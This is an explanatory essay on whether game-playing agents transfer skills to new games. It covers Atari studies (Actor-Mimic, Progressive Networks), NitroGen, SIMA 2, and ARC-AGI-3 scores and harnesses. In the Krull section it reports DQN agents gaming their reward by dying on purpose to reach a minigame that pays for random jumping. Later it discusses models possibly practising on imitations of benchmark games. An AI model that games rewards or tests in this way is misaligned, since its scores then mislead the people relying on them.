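It is unclear whether OpenAI ever published results on transfer between whole games. After the Sonic contest, its main benchmarks, CoinRun and Procgen, again tested agents on new levels of a game they had already trained on. Most of the evidence on whole-game transfer comes from other laboratories, and some of it is older than Gym Retro.

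### Practicing on thirteen Atari games

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, tested whether practice on some Atari games helps an agent learn others. Their method had three stages:

1. They trained a separate DQN expert on each practice game.
2. They trained one student network to imitate all the experts. The experts' value estimates could be on very different scales from one game to the next, so the student learned to match probabilities instead.
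3. They removed the student's last layer and used the remaining weights as the starting point for an ordinary DQN on a new game.

This formula converts an expert's values into probabilities:

> probability of action a = e^(Q(a) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(Q(b) ÷ τ), where the sum covers every available action b

Q(a) is the expert's estimate of the value of action a, and τ sets how strongly the probabilities favor the best action. With τ = 1, two actions with values of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73 and 27 percent.

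The student practiced on 13 games, and the researchers tested its weights on seven others. It trained for only 4 million frames per game, because longer practice made transfer worse. Joint PPO on Sonic had a similar limit, beyond which more practice no longer helped on new levels. The table compares DQN agents that started from random weights with agents that started from the student's weights:

| New game | Random start, 3 million frames | Pre-trained, 3 million frames | Random start, 10 million frames | Pre-trained, 10 million frames |
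|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 29 | 216 | 259 | 311 |
| *Gopher* | 1,360 | 1,362 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
| *Krull* | 6,576 | 6,838 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| *Road Runner* | 16,263 | 19,483 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
| *Robotank* | 10 | 11 | 34 | 23 |
| *Star Gunner* | 928 | 978 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| *Video Pinball* | 6,780 | 95,949 | 11,893 | 123,337 |

Pre-training helped greatly in *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*. It also helped in *Star Gunner*, especially with a second version of the student that had learned to predict both the experts' moves and their internal features. That version reached 18,111 points after 3 million frames. In the other four games the benefit was small or absent, and in *Robotank* the pre-trained agent fell behind. Small differences in the table mean little, because scores swung widely during training. For example, the pre-trained agent's *Video Pinball* score fell from 143,729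 to 57,114 between 4 and 5 million frames.

Parisotto and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the games have in common. A network that has learned to find the ball in *Pong*, one of the practice games, starts with an advantage in two other games about keeping a ball in play. *Robotank*, where the player aims a tank's gun from a first-person view, resembled none of the practice games. This explanation is plausible, but a direct test would need a second student network that had never played *Pong*.

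*Krull* had a different problem. One of its several small games, set on a spider's web, gives very high rewards for jumping about almost at random. Every DQN agent, pre-trained or not, learned to die on purpose in the first small game, run to the web and jump in a corner until the spider killed it. Skills from other games are of little use once an agent has found such an easy source of points.

### Keeping the old network

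Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, tried a method that keeps what an agent learned in earlier games. Fine-tuning changes the old weights and can destroy useful features. A progressive network instead freezes the old network and trains a new one beside it. Each layer of the new network receives input from both:

> new layer = f(W × previous layer of the new network + U × previous layer of the old network)

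Here *f* is a fixed function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and U, so the new network can use the old features or learn to ignore them.

The researchers trained agents on *Pong*, *River Raid* or *Seaquest*, or on several of these in turn, and then on 12 other Atari games. They also tested transfer between versions of *Pong* with flipped, enlarged, noisy or recolored pictures. They scored each agent by its average over the whole of training on the new game, as the Sonic benchmark does. In the table, 100 percent is the score of an agent that trained only on the new game:

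| Method | *Pong* versions, mean | *Pong* versions, median | Other Atari games, mean | Other Atari games, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the last layer | 35% | 7% | 41% | 21% |
| Retrain the whole network | 181% | 160% | 133% | 110% |
| Progressive, one earlier game | 209% | 169% | 132% | 112% |
| Progressive, two earlier games | 222% | 183% | 140% | 111% |
| Progressive, three earlier games | | | 141% | 116% |

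The typical gain between unrelated games was only 10 to 16 percent, though the means are higher because a few games gained a lot. Progressive networks improved learning in 8 of the 12 games and slowed it in two. Ordinary fine-tuning improved learning in five.

On the same measure, joint training more than doubled PPO's score on Sonic but raised Rainbow's only slightly. The comparison is rough because the algorithms differed and the Atari agents could train on a new game for up to 40 million steps, while the Sonic agents had 1 million. Earlier training matters less when an agent has longer to learn the new task.

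Agents that kept their old visual features and retrained only the last layer did much worse than agents trained from scratch. The features learned in one game were therefore a poor basis for playing another. Even for a mirror image of *Pong*, the network had to relearn how to act on the positions of the ball and paddle, though it could reuse the features that detected them.

Rusu and colleagues point out that Atari games differ in appearance, controls and strategy, and that some pairs have nothing obvious in common. They suspected that even *Pong* and *Breakout* might be too different to share visual features, because the paddles move vertically in one and horizontally in the other. The *Breakout* result in *Actor-Mimic* is evidence against that suspicion, if practice on *Pong* caused it.

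Transfer was best when the new network added some features of its own to the old visual features, and worst when it relied entirely on the old ones. Relying on them may hurt because familiar features quickly lead the agent to a mediocre way of playing, after which it stops exploring.

### More than a thousand games

By 2026, researchers could train one network on about as many games as the full Gym Retro release contained. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of online videos from more than 1,000 games. The network learned by predicting which buttons a human player would press, given the picture on the screen, rather than by trial and error.

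Most gameplay videos don't include the player's inputs, so the researchers chose videos with a picture of the controller in one corner, where the pressed buttons light up. A program read the button presses from this picture. The researchers covered the picture before training because the network could otherwise have copied the button presses from it, just as the overfitted Atari agents had relied on hint pixels.

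To test transfer, they left one game out of training, then fine-tuned the network on a limited amount of recorded play from that game. They compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings. They did this for two games:

- In a role-playing game with 3D combat, pre-training raised the rate of completed tasks by an average of 25 percent.
- In a dungeon game viewed from above at an angle, the average gain was 10 percent.

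These are relative gains, so a 25 percent improvement would raise a success rate from 40 to 50 percent. Magne and colleagues attribute the difference to the training videos, in which 3D action games were more common than games like the second one. In the role-playing game, with only 30 hours of recordings for fine-tuning, pre-training helped most with combat (52 percent) and navigation (25 percent), but improved tasks specific to that game by only 5 percent. Two games are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the Atari results. Agents transfer what the games have in common, and training on a thousand games makes it more likely that some resemble the new one.

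The meaning of "unseen" also becomes less clear when an agent starts from a language model. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) built an agent on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and trained it on seven commercial games and three research environments. They then tested it on two games they had kept out of its gameplay training, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*. But Gemini had already learned the names and appearance of many things in *Minecraft* from the large amount of material about it on the internet. The team chose *Minecraft* partly to see how much this would help. *ASKA* was a stricter test because it had only been available since June 2024.

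### Hidden games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest current equivalent to the hidden levels in the Retro Contest. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions to measure progress toward general intelligence, released it in March 2026. It has 135 small games, each with several levels. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration and keeps 110 hidden.

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games. They also compared the games with each other, and judged two games probably too similar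 if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games refers to this standard and does not mean that an average person solves them all. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

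The score rewards learning from few actions. For each completed level, it compares the agent's number of actions with roughly the median for people who finished that level:

> level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Efficient agents can earn a little extra, up to a limit. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one-fifteenth of the score and the last one-third. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human on a level. The games are deterministic, like the original Atari collection, but an algorithm such as the Brute would run out of actions long before it found a winning sequence.

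At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led on the hidden games with 0.50 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent, according to the April version of the foundation's paper. An agent that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7 percent.

### Perfect scores on the public games

The 25 public games illustrate the problem that critics raised in 2018. The foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results, also has a system called Tycho at 100 percent on the public games in July 2026. Tycho builds and tests a working model of each game's rules, which is a far more general method than replaying moves, but its score doesn't establish how well it would do on hidden games.

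The foundation saw how large the difference could be when it asked researchers to build *harnesses*, the software that passes a game to a language model and returns the model's moves. The researchers designed them around three public games, and the foundation then tested them on all 25, most of which the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0 percent with and without the harness.

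This resembles tuning Sonic agents to the leaderboard levels, except that the designers put their knowledge into the harness, the software around the model. The foundation therefore excludes harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 from its official rankings, and it does not rank any system by its score on the public games.

### From 0.50 to 62.7 percent, and to 99.9

Scores on the hidden games rose quickly after the release. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9 percent with a different harness.

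The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier output they keep. Language models like Astra produce private reasoning before they answer. The Standard harness discards this reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the hidden games. It found that the model had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn and eventually lost access to its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized the history, Sol's score on the *public* games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

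ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on the hidden games, at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting with the Provider Adapter, so losing its earlier reasoning caused much of its difficulty under the Standard harness. The adapter contains no strategies for these games, and the human testers could also remember their own reasoning. This is an argument for treating 99.9 percent as a fair measure of what Astra can do with its normal memory.

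Astra's 99.9 percent isn't fairly comparable with older scores from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction before the release that AI systems would need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

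### What prior training changes

One part of the 2018 criticism doesn't apply to Astra's scores, because they come from hidden games with different rules, where an agent can't succeed by repeating moves from a training level. If the games stayed hidden, the scores are evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game while playing it.

These results are not evidence that the methods used on Sonic now generalize. A Sonic agent started with random weights and had to learn what a wall or an enemy was from at most a few dozen levels. Astra had already learned from a vast amount of text and other data before its first ARC-AGI-3 game. During play it recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". These notes let it carry a rule from one level to the next without changing its weights.

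Agents that learn mostly from the games themselves have done less well. The winner of a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games scored 12.58 percent. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, then explored in search of a winning combination. ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what made Sonic difficult, because its games wait for each move and never test reaction time.

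Astra may also have practiced on similar games. A developer could generate millions of imitations of the public games and train a model on them, without access to the hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colors in its reasoning, although the foundation's prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. There is no such evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3, but a high score alone can't rule out this kind of practice.

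On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones. This gap doesn't establish overfitting, because the foundation deliberately made the hidden games harder. CoinRun's training and test levels came from the same generator, so the gap between training and test scores was a much cleaner measure of overfitting.

Some of the hidden games are more secret than others. Astra's scores come from 55 "semi-private" games. The foundation has to send these to a company's servers whenever it tests a model there, which carries some risk of a leak. It reserves the other 55 for its own competition and shares them with very few partners. A leak would be a less likely explanation for a high score on those games, though practice on imitations would still be possible.
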